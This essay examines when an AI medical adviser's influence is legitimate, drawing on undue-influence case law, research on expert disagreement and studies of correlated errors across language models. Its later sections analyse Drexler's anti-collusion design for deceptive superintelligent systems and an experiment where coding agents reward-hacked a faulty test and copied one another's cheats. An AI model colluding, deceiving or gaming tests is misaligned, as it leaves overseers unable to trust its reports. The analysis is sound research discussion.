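In Oberman's model, people keep their goals but become less able to achieve them. Oberman leaves aside the possibility that a relationship with an adviser changes what people want.

Imagine that two hundred people move to a remote valley to live by an AI adviser's recommendations. The gate is never locked, and a fund gives anyone who leaves enough money to live on for a year. After ten years nobody has left, and the members say they are happy and have lost interest in the outside world. Is the adviser's influence over them legitimate?

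Political philosophers have had a similar argument about religious and cultural groups. Chandran Kukathas argued that a group's authority over its members can rest largely on their freedom to leave. Susan Moller Okin replied that the members who most need this freedom are often the least able to use it, because the group has shaped their education and their sense of what they may want. Her main concern was girls who grow up in patriarchal communities. The people in the valley arrived as adults, but an adviser that talked to them every day for ten years could also have strongly influenced what they want.

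The members could have become content in either of two ways. They might have tried the life, argued about it, visited friends outside and gradually come to prefer it. Or the adviser might have praised them whenever they deferred to it, told them mostly bad news about the outside world and treated each doubt as a sign of stress. The gate was open in both cases, but only the second seems to wrong them.

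A defender of exit could reply that the members with the second history do not have real exit, because they can no longer notice that they should leave. That may be true, but to apply this test, someone has to judge whether they should leave or whether the adviser changed their wishes in an acceptable way. Knowing that the gate is open does not settle either question, so exit alone is not sufficient for legitimate influence.

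People's values often change for the better, as when someone learns to love a new kind of music. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, proposes that a change in values is illegitimate to the extent that it undermines the person's ability to direct the process. This explains the difference between the two histories without requiring anyone to decide whether life in the valley is good. The test is harder to apply to less extreme cases, because nobody chooses all the influences on their values, and an adviser could leave people able to object at every step and still largely determine how their values change.

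Philosophers call a related problem adaptive preferences. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the story to describe people who unconsciously adjust their wishes to what they can have, as opposed to those who do so deliberately. When someone has no other options, their contentment is weak evidence that they have what they would otherwise want.

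The valley's members are free to leave. But if they can no longer hold a job or plan a week without the adviser, life outside would be much worse for them than it was when they arrived. In that sense, the life they could once have had outside is now out of reach, even though nobody is stopping them from leaving.

Margondai and colleagues call a version of this problem preference inversion. They apply the term only when a person prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it adequately without help, and denies or plays down the loss. Someone who uses a calculator and admits their long division is rusty does not qualify. The idea is still a theory without data of its own, but researchers can test for a lost ability without judging the person's values.

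Members of the valley could, for example, spend a few months outside with some support and then decide whether to return. A short trial would be unfair, because people need time to recover skills they haven't used. Even a long trial might miss the problem, since someone could manage well outside and still want to go back because of ten years of one-sided advice.

Ruth faces a smaller version of this risk. After weeks of conversation, she may want the operation without knowing how far the adviser has changed her priorities. Before the first consultation, she could write down how she weighs an early death against years of anxiety. She could later check whether her priorities had changed, and discuss any change with someone who had no part in those conversations.

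## Second opinions in law, philosophy and experiment

For more than two hundred years, English judges have had to decide how much outside advice helps someone who trusts the wrong person. They do so under the doctrine of undue influence, which lets a court undo a gift or contract that one person obtained by misusing influence over another. Some cases involve threats or bullying. In others there is no pressure, because the weaker person already tends to agree to whatever the stronger one proposes. The leading modern account of the doctrine is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court.

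### When courts presume undue influence

Misuse of trust is hard to prove because it usually happens in private. Courts therefore help a claimant who can show that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, and that the transaction calls for explanation because ordinary motives do not readily account for it. The other person then has to produce evidence that she acted freely. If he has none, the court infers that he abused her trust.

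For some relationships, including doctor and patient, the claimant does not have to prove that she trusted the other person, but she must still show that the transaction calls for explanation. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main judgment in *Etridge*, thought the law would deserve ridicule if it presumed undue influence whenever a child gave a parent a birthday present or a patient agreed to pay a doctor's reasonable fee.

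An operation that a doctor recommends on ordinary medical grounds needs no special explanation either, and no court can reverse it afterwards. So the doctrine would probably not help Ruth directly. It would be different if she had signed her house over to the company that makes her adviser. But the cases are a good record of how outside advice can fail, and they judge relationships more than acts. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) quotes a Victorian judge's explanation that the court steps in to prevent abuse of the relationship, even if the recipient of a gift did nothing wrong. In *Daniel v Drew* (2005), Lord Justice Ward said that presumed undue influence is mostly about a failure to make sure that independent advice was available.

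### What makes outside advice count

Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, promised poverty and obedience, and gave its Mother Superior large sums of money and railway stock. She left in 1879 and sued six years later. In *Allcard v Skinner*, the Court of Appeal found that the Mother Superior had neither pressured her excessively nor gained personally (Allen, 2022). But the sisterhood's rules stopped members from seeking outside advice without the Mother Superior's consent. Lord Justice Bowen held that someone with that kind of influence over a giver could not benefit from a gift unless the giver had had "full and free opportunity for counsel and advice outside". Miss Allcard still lost because she had waited too long to claim.

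An AI adviser could get a similar result without a convent rule by telling Ruth that other sources will only confuse her.

An outside adviser is not much use without the facts. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1928), a very old woman had given property to the nephew who managed her affairs. A solicitor had explained the deed and satisfied himself that she understood it and was signing freely. He acted in good faith, but he had not found out that the gift was almost everything she owned, and he had not told her that she could keep the property while she lived and leave it to her nephew in her will. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from British colonies, set the gift aside.

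A second AI adviser would be in the solicitor's position if it worked only from the first one's summary of Ruth's case. It needs the scans and records themselves. With those, it might also suggest a gentler procedure that the first adviser never mentioned.

*Etridge* concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Banks had been asking solicitors to confirm that they had explained the documents to the wives, whose lawyers argued that this advice was often so perfunctory that the whole system was a charade. The House of Lords set minimum standards for the advice. The solicitor must meet the wife without her husband present and explain in plain language what she is signing and how much she could lose. He must tell her that the decision is hers and check whether she wants to go ahead. The bank must send him the financial information he needs.

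Lord Nicholls did not require a solicitor who acted for the wife alone, because a separate solicitor would cost more and a solicitor who already knew the family might advise her better. He relied instead on the solicitor's professional duties to her and obligation to withdraw if his interests conflicted. This compromise is debatable even for solicitors, and it is harder to defend for two AI products from one company, which may owe Ruth no comparable duties.

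The procedure was also for the bank's benefit. Once a solicitor has confirmed that he advised the wife, the bank can normally enforce the loan even if he advised her badly, and she is left to sue him. A company could likewise use second opinions to protect itself, by having Ruth tick a box to say she has consulted someone else.

Someone also has to decide when outside advice is compulsory. In the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), a couple had borrowed £384,000, of which £39,500 was to pay off the man's own debts. The lower courts had looked at the loan as a whole and treated it as joint borrowing, which required no special steps. The Supreme Court held that the bank should have followed the *Etridge* procedure, because more than a trivial part of the loan went on one partner's debts. Lenders can apply this test because they can see whose debts a loan will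 pay, even though they cannot see how much influence one partner has over the other. A hospital could similarly require an outside opinion before any dangerous operation, without measuring how dependent each patient has become on the adviser.

### Understanding is not the same as choosing freely

When Miss Allcard lost at her first trial, The Spectator reported that she was a free agent because she was unusually intelligent and had known exactly what she was doing. Lord Nicholls rejected that inference in *Etridge*, saying that someone can fully understand a large gift and still make it under another person's influence.

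*Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), an Australian case, shows that a second opinion may not protect someone who has little freedom to act on it. Ms Thorne had moved to Australia to marry Mr Kennedy, a rich property developer. Eleven days before the wedding, he gave her a financial agreement and said there would be no wedding unless she signed. Her own solicitor called it "terrible", the worst she had ever seen, and told her not to sign. She signed it, and then a similar one after the wedding. If the relationship had ended, she would have had no job, visa or home in the country. Australia's High Court set both agreements aside.

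Maher and Puttick (2020), in *Reconsidering Independent Advice*, use the case to distinguish between advice meant to inform someone about a transaction and advice meant to free them from the influence pushing them into it. Ms Thorne's solicitor informed her very well, but the court asked whether the advice had freed her, and treated her willingness to sign a terrible agreement as further evidence that it had not.

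Ms Thorne lacked freedom, but the donor in *Hammond v Osborn and Another* lacked information. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, gave £297,005, about 92% of his liquid assets, to a neighbour who had looked after him. The trial judge believed that the gift was Mr Pritler's own idea. The neighbour had asked him if he was sure, but had not told him the total or discussed the large tax bill that would follow. The appeal judges held that a spontaneous wish to give was not enough, and that independent advice is usually the crucial evidence. A second opinion that supplied only freedom or only information could not have protected both Ms Thorne and Mr Pritler.

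Some commentators worry that *Thorne* treats people as unable to decide for themselves even after good advice. Maher and Puttick point out that it may also create a perverse incentive, because the more strongly a solicitor advises against a deal, the easier the deal may be to escape later. *Etridge* more firmly protects the right to make a bad decision. A competent adult may reject advice for her own reasons, and a solicitor should normally refuse to act only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her.

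The two cases can be reconciled. *Thorne* was a dispute with the person who had exerted the influence, while *Etridge* was mainly about when a bank could rely on a wife's signature. People also reject advice for different reasons. A wife who backs her husband's business because she believes in it has weighed the advice and decided against it, whereas Ms Thorne had no acceptable way to follow the advice she was given. Of the three conditions, she had a second opinion but no exit, and the second opinion could not make up for the lack of an exit.

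### The novice and the two experts

The solicitors in these cases explained things their clients could mostly understand, but Ruth may not be able to tell which of two conflicting opinions is better. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/two-expert problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked whether a novice who knows too little about a subject to judge a dispute directly can ever have good reason to believe one expert over the other, and he listed five kinds of evidence she might use.

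A layperson comparing two experts can start with their arguments. Even if she cannot follow the substance, she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other repeatedly fails to. Goldman treated this as indirect evidence of expertise, but warned that a quick, smooth manner may show only skill at debating. The warning matters more with AI advisers, because participants in persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could hardly tell when an AI was giving them false information.

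The novice can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman showed that numbers alone may add nothing. Suppose expert A has given an opinion and B then agrees. This makes A's opinion more credible only if

P(B agrees | A is right) > P(B agrees | A is wrong).

If B is a disciple who repeats whatever A says, the probability that B agrees is 1 whether A is right or wrong, so B's agreement is no evidence that A is right. Adding a thousand more disciples wouldn't change this. B doesn't have to be completely independent of A, but must have some ability to notice when A is wrong. Ruth could ask the same AI model in ten windows and get ten matching answers without learning much. Asking different models would be better, to the extent that they don't make the same mistakes.

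The third source is the judgment of people qualified to assess experts, including judgments expressed through degrees and professional licences. For AI advisers, the equivalents are regulators, auditors and examinations. Auditors can test an adviser by planting errors in patient files, but if they cannot follow its reasoning, they must judge it mainly by its results.

A novice can also consider the experts' interests and biases. If a surgeon earns money from each operation and another doctor does not, she can take that into account without knowing any medicine. Ruth can find out who owns each adviser and perhaps how the owner makes money. She will have more trouble discovering a bias that training produced by accident, which even the company may not know about.

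Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice cannot check an astronomer's calculations, but if the astronomer predicts an eclipse, she can go outside and look. Track records could be better evidence about AI advisers than about human ones. A hospital can give two systems the same ten thousand old cases and compare their recommendations with what happened, which it could never do with two surgeons. But it still cannot tell from old cases how patients who had an operation would have fared without it.

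Track records and known financial interests are the most reliable evidence when both experts are AI systems. Agreement is useful if the systems can catch each other's errors, and assessors are useful if they have something to measure. How convincing each adviser sounds should count for very little, although it is the evidence Ruth will have.

### What disagreement is worth

Suppose a hospital has tested two advisers on whether to operate or wait. In this invented example, A is right in 90% of cases and B in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, which is an optimistic assumption.

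Both will be right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%, so when they agree, they are right about 97% of the time. They disagree in the remaining 26% of cases, and A is right in about 69% of those.

If Ruth has to follow one adviser, she should still pick A whenever they disagree. B then never changes her choice, so the second opinion does not by itself raise her accuracy above 90%. It does let her distinguish cases where the advisers agree from cases where they disagree.

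That can still be valuable if she can act on it. Whenever A and B disagree, she could follow a third adviser that is as good as B and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs. She would then be right 92.8% of the time overall. Or she might accept a dangerous operation when there is a 97% chance that she needs it, but wait for another scan when the chance is 69%. If she has no time for another test and no one else to ask, she may get only a more accurate sense of her own uncertainty.

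### What people do with two opinions

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested second opinions in three preregistered experiments. Online workers read film reviews and decided whether each was positive or negative, with a recommendation from an AI model. In the first experiment, 428 people judged 20 reviews, and the AI was right on 15 of them. Some participants also saw another worker's judgment.

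Participants who saw a second opinion were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong (over-reliance), but more likely to reject it when it was right (under-reliance). Their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They also took longer and felt more confident when they were correct. A second experiment, with 516 people, gave similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI model.

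Accuracy stayed the same partly because over-reliance could occur on only five of the reviews, while under-reliance could occur on fifteen. A fall of nine percentage points in over-reliance would therefore be cancelled out by a rise of three points in under-reliance. As with challenges, a second opinion has more opportunities to do harm when the first adviser is better.

Some of the second opinions were also poor. One group saw judgments that matched the AI's on only about 30% of the reviews. The AI was correct on about three-quarters of the reviews, so those judgments could have been correct on at most about 55%, little better than guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a good second opinion would do.

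In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion. As a group, they showed much the same pattern as before, except that they no longer took more time. Lu and colleagues also compared the people who made at least one request with similar people who had no second opinions. Those who made requests relied less on the AI when it was wrong, without rejecting it more often when it was right, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because people who ask for help may differ from people who don't.

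If the result holds, it favours making second opinions available on request. The undue influence cases support requiring them, because someone who trusts an adviser completely is the least likely to ask. A reasonable compromise would be to require a second opinion for grave decisions, as the Supreme Court did for loans, and leave it optional for others.

*Calibrating Reliance* (2026), by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, combined six studies of more than 300 medical professionals who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy images. They recorded a diagnosis, saw a second opinion from a simulated AI that was typically about 80% accurate, and then gave a final answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their diagnosis to match it only 28% of the time. Rejecting good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Average accuracy still rose slightly, by 2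 percentage points according to the paper's summary and 3.5 according to its pooled results.

The paper also reports that appropriate reliance was only 28%, but this sounds worse than it is. When the doctor and the AI were both right from the start, the measure counted a success only if the doctor became more confident, so a doctor who was already certain could not pass. Because the AI agreed with the doctors in nearly three-quarters of cases, this rule must have lowered the score considerably.

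Doctors improved even in two studies where the AI was less accurate than they were on average. In the X-ray study, accuracy rose by about nine points, though only seven specialists took part and they read just twelve images. Perhaps disagreement with the AI made them look again. Looking again would help a doctor who can read an X-ray, but it wouldn't help Ruth, who can't interpret her scan.

The doctors had committed to an answer before they saw another opinion, whereas the online workers saw the AI's recommendation from the start. The tasks and people were too different for a direct comparison, but both results fit the familiar finding that people give too much weight to their own initial view. If Ruth wants to give a second opinion fair weight, she should probably get it before she makes up her mind.

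### How people choose whom to ask

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the second adviser, whereas Ruth would choose her own and might look for one that agrees with her.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and justified it by those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared about less. The third appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option. When participants chose which adviser they would rather ask, they picked the third most often, in 40% of cases.

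Participants were more cautious about giving an adviser responsibility. When asked which of the three advisers they would use for new tasks, they shifted towards the one that shared both their values and their decision, though no adviser was a consistent favourite. They rejected all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them.

This result is easy to over-interpret, because Park and colleagues inferred what each person's values favoured from the questionnaire and did not ask what they would do. Someone who values security might still want to take the art residency, and like an adviser that offers a respectable reason for it. Even so, the participants were not simply choosing the adviser that came closest to their questionnaire answers.

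An adviser that starts from Ruth's values but reaches a different conclusion could be what she needs for the part of her decision that depends on those values. But the dilemmas had no right answer, and sharing her values does not make an adviser better at assessing arteries. People who choose advisers by how they reason about values could easily end up with two that suit them but are wrong about the same medical facts.

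### When there is nobody to ask

Suppose Ruth wakes with a sudden, tearing pain in her back. Her AI adviser tells her that an artery may have burst and that she should call an ambulance at once, and she does. The advice does not wrong her, even though she had no time to consult anyone else.

The advice Ruth received would be just as legitimate if she had downloaded the adviser that night. Its legitimacy therefore doesn't depend on her having had months to ask her doctor whether the adviser was any good, a chance that someone who thinks a second opinion is always necessary might count as a second opinion in a broader sense. Lack of time excuses the missing second opinion, as it did for the friend on the subway platform. English law doesn't always require independent advice either. In *Inche Noriah*, Lord Hailsham refused to treat independent legal advice as the only possible proof that someone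 had acted freely, though he thought that in some cases no other proof would be enough.

An exception for emergencies gives an adviser a reason to create them. Mr Kennedy could have presented the agreement earlier than eleven days before the wedding, and the Australian judges suggested that time to reflect on advice could be an important factor in such cases. An AI adviser could hurry Ruth far more easily, by telling her every week that her artery might burst before the week is out. The exception should cover only real urgency that the adviser did not cause, but Ruth cannot check this at three in the morning.

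The adviser can reduce the danger by telling her to call an ambulance, which commits her to very little and takes her to people who can examine her and disagree with its advice. An adviser that told her to swallow a powerful drug, or to let a robot operate immediately, would be using the emergency to shut other people out. Sometimes only an irreversible step can save her, and then any check has to come afterwards, for example from a hospital that counts how often the adviser's urgent warnings prove justified.

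## Whether different AI advisers are independent of one another

In the earlier example, advisers A and B were right about 97% of the time when they agreed, but the example assumed that their mistakes were unrelated. Real advisers may have learned from the same flawed studies and so make mistakes about the same patients. They may also have a reason not to correct each other's mistakes, for instance if one company sells both and earns money from surgery.

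Two advisers have independent errors if a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. They have independent interests if neither gains by covering for the other. A second opinion needs both kinds of independence. Suppose two rival companies train their advisers on the same clinical trial, which left out patients like Ruth. Each company would gladly expose the other's mistake, but neither adviser can detect it. Now suppose one company sells two advisers that are built very differently, but trains both to favour surgery. Either could catch the other's mistakes, but neither would tell Ruth about them.

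### What correlated errors do to a second opinion

Suppose two advisers each give the wrong answer 10% of the time when the choice is to operate or wait. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 10% of 10% of cases, or 1%. More generally:

P(both wrong) = *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

*p* is each adviser's error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the advisers are always wrong together. If *p* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.5, both advisers are wrong in 5.5% of cases (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055).

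When Ruth's first adviser is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), which is the formula divided by *p*. This chance is 10% if their errors are independent and 55% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, the second opinion catches fewer than half of the first adviser's mistakes.

| Correlation (*r*) | Both wrong | Second repeats the first's mistake | Advisers agree | Wrong when they agree |
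|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 82% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% | 86.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 91% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

As the correlation between the advisers rises, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A patient who judged pairs of advisers by how often they agreed would therefore prefer the worse pair.

The formula assumes the question has only two possible answers, so two wrong advisers must agree. If there are several treatments to choose from, the advisers may be wrong in different ways, and Ruth could tell from their disagreement that something was wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context* reports that six models all missed the same 16 questions in Chinese medical examinations, but their wrong answers differed on 13 of them.

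### How often models make the same mistakes

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured the correlation in the formula for fifteen models from nine developers. It averaged 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. At 0.46, if two advisers each had a 10% error rate, one would be wrong in about half of the cases the other got wrong. The correlation was only slightly higher between models from the same developer than between models from different developers.

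*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

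When a question has more than two possible answers, a second adviser can be wrong without repeating the first one's mistake, so one needs to measure both how often it is also wrong and how often it then picks the same wrong answer. If the second adviser is wrong on half of the first one's mistakes, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats about 30% of the first one's wrong answers. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different models and questions.

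Kim and colleagues also found more matching errors among models that shared a developer or an architecture, and among more accurate models even when they shared neither. The last result is a problem for Ruth, who would naturally want to consult the two best advisers. *Comparative performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 on China’s National Medical Licensing Examination* reports a similar overlap between two models from the same developer, DeepSeek. Each missed about 1,000 questions, including 715 that both missed.

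Asking more AI advisers does not necessarily produce a more reliable answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. This was partly because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, though weak models can also outvote a strong one even when their errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly estimates that a panel of nine AI judges is worth about two independent votes.

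Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a large group fails together. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed the same 17, more than twice as many as the pairwise correlations predicted. Some of these failures could be errors in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would make all the models that answered correctly look wrong.

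The reported correlation is higher still for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

This figure is hard to interpret because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two people independently picked random numbers between 40% and 60% for every event, both would be roughly 50 points too low whenever an event happened and 50 points too high whenever it didn't. Their errors would be almost perfectly correlated even though their forecasts were unrelated. Some of the 0.77, and perhaps much of it, comes from subtracting the same outcome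 from both forecasts.

### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Advisers that share no particular weakness can still make correlated errors, just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are easy cases, on which each adviser has a 2.5% chance of error, and 200 are hard cases, on which the chance is 40%. Each adviser is wrong 10% of the time overall. If their errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong on about 32 patients, compared with the 10 expected from their overall error rates alone. The correlation between their errors is 0.25.

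"Monoculture" is the worry that AI models are so alike that a single flaw could affect them all. Measuring it requires a baseline for how much independent models would agree anyway. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data of Kim and colleagues with a baseline that let questions differ in difficulty. The agreement above the baseline shrank considerably, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the baseline.

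This does not prove that the models are independent. The analysis has to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a blind spot that all the models share looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between those models seemed to vanish, but it reappeared as they added models from other developers. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any agreement. For the larger leaderboard, which consists mainly of open models, they conclude that some monoculture remains, because the models cluster by origin rather than by what they are good at.

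The right baseline depends on the decision. If Ruth wants to know how likely a second adviser is to catch a mistake, she needs the uncorrected figure, since two wrong answers harm her equally whether her case is hard or the advisers share a blind spot. A hospital choosing which second adviser to buy needs to know why both advisers were wrong. If the case is hard, any adviser of similar quality will struggle with it, and another scan may be a better use of money. A different kind of adviser could help with a shared blind spot.

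### Where shared errors come from

Spiro suggests that models resemble one another because they have similar architectures and learn from much of the same internet text, and because developers then adjust them with human feedback in similar ways. These explanations are plausible, but the forecasting study did not test them separately.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes mathematically between mistakes that come from the training data and mistakes that come from chance events in training. Suppose one patient in a thousand has Ruth's form of the disease. A random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with it. Every adviser trained on such a sample would lack the same information, and retraining on the same sample would not supply it. With 3,000 patients the chance falls to 5%, and with 5,000 it is below 1%. If two companies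 each recruited their own 1,000 patients, both samples would miss Ruth's form about 14% of the time.

If the data do include such patients, and an adviser got Ruth's case wrong only because of chance in its training, a second model trained on the same data may get it right. Retraining is much cheaper than recruiting patients, but it helps only with this kind of mistake. Cohen and colleagues prove that in some cases only more data will reduce the chance that all the models fail together.

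### Finding an adviser that errs differently

The fact that two AI advisers come from different developers is weak evidence that they make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model, which come from different developers, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The checking stage helped most when it paired a reluctant model with a decisive one, though this is based on only six combinations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise found that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors.

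Some models seem to differ a good deal. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated from a standard on 62 tasks. Claude's and Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.12, while those of eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. A hospital therefore has to measure the correlation between the two models it plans to use.

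Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, describe a way to look for pairs of models that may be less likely to fail together, without needing an answer key. They used a file-compression program to compare 38 models' replies to open-ended prompts. If two texts share many patterns, a compressed file containing both is not much larger than a compressed file containing one. After correcting for the mix of characters in the texts, they compared these results with the models' errors on separate tests. A measure of shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in the replies' meaning alone predicted almost none of the shared failure. The relationship between compression similarity and shared failure is modest, so the method could produce a shortlist of pairs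 but could not replace testing them on real cases.

Two advisers may also be less likely to make the same mistake if they reach their answers in different ways. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn descriptions of programs into precise formal statements. When the two attempts used different formal languages, the rate at which wrong attempts matched fell from 25% to 22% on one set of tasks and from 10% to 6% on another. By analogy, one medical adviser could start from the scan and another from the outcomes of similar patients.

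A human doctor probably differs more from an AI adviser than another AI system does. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* used more than 2,000 written medical cases and found that mixed groups of doctors and language models beat groups of only doctors or only models. This suggests that a doctor can give a useful second opinion even when the AI is more accurate.

If two advisers have error rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both are wrong is *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). Suppose Ruth's AI adviser is wrong 10% of the time. If a doctor is wrong 20% of the time and the correlation is 0.1, the doctor would catch 68% of the adviser's mistakes. A second AI system that is wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, would catch 45%. But the doctor would also dispute about 19% of the adviser's correct answers, while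 the second AI would dispute 5%. The doctor is the better choice if Ruth can follow up a disagreement with another test, but may be the worse choice if she can't.

### Could the advisers collude?

None of this helps if the second adviser has a reason to keep quiet. Most obviously, one company may own both products or pay the other company for referrals. Rivalry between the companies doesn't guarantee that the second adviser will speak up either, because two competitors that both earn money from operations can both favour surgery without any agreement between them. It matters how the advisers' aims relate to Ruth's. The convex hull condition makes this precise, and is met if some mixture of the advisers' aims would match hers.

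A harder problem arises if AI systems have goals of their own. Eric Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* considers superintelligent systems that answer questions and might deceive people. He argues that people could get trustworthy answers from a group of such systems without trusting any one of them, as long as the systems do not collude. The essay adapts an argument from his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*.

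Collusion is harder among many different AI systems that have opposed tasks, communicate little and do not deal with each other repeatedly, especially if a single defector can ruin it. Drexler points out that developers have ordinary reasons to prefer such an arrangement. To get good answers, they would want several systems to propose answers and others to look for faults. They could give each system only the information its task requires, and use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier questions.

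Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive answer, each with a 20% chance of exposing it. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. But if all ten reason alike and therefore make the same choice, the chance stays at 20%.

Sceptics argue that if twenty systems far more capable than people would all do better by cooperating than by exposing one another, people should not be confident that they can design a situation in which the systems won't cooperate. The systems would only need to find an arrangement that each preferred to being caught, even if their goals differed. They might not need to communicate much if each could predict how the others would reason. Exactly opposed goals would rule out such an arrangement, but training may be too imprecise to produce them.

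This reply assumes that the systems have lasting goals beyond the current question, and that each can count on the others to keep a bargain. Drexler rejects the first assumption, holding that a system can perform a task at a superintelligent level without being an agent with goals in the wider world. His own argument assumes that developers can control what each system learns during training and sees in use, and can make the systems different enough. The arrangement also needs someone who can tell whether an exposure is true.

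Neither side has a proof. An intermediate view is that two unconstrained systems would probably collude if they became capable enough, while a large and carefully designed group might not. This view seems a sensible default for planning because it does not assume that the systems lack goals. It is discouraging for a patient who picks two similar products, since her group is small and she has no control over its design. A hospital or regulator could do more, for example by using several critics and giving none of them information about the others.

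### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI systems can also lose their independence without colluding, by seeing each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, each given a programming problem to solve. One of the tests on the solution was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests and told them to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test anyway.

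Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. They may have cheated partly because the acceptance suggested that cheating was allowed, and partly because the cheat was the only kind of code that passed. The apparent permission clearly mattered, because cheating fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

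Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed it had been accepted. In another experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the number fell to 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

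Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The habit also did not always last, since every agent in the large networks followed the rule on the next problem. The tasks were also unlike medical advice, because an honest agent had no way to pass.

Still, something similar could happen in a hospital that scored its advisers by how many patients accepted their recommendations. If one adviser raised its score by exaggerating risks, others that could read its successful conversations might start doing the same. Each adviser should therefore give its opinion before seeing anyone else's. Vaid's results support Drexler's advice to limit communication, but they also show a drawback, because agents had to communicate to share the warnings that reduced cheating. A hospital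 could let advisers send warnings to its staff without letting the advisers read one another's answers, but the staff would have to act before the exaggerated recommendation counted as a success.

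## Competition between advisers with different aims

Courts have long relied on rivalry between biased sources. A judge who hears both a prosecutor and a defence lawyer may learn more than either wanted to reveal. If this worked with AI advisers, Ruth would not have to find one that shared her aims. She could consult several with competing aims, each of which would have a reason to point out what the others had omitted. Unlike a right to challenge the first adviser, this might bring to light the gentler procedure that the adviser never mentioned.

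### What a single biased adviser reveals

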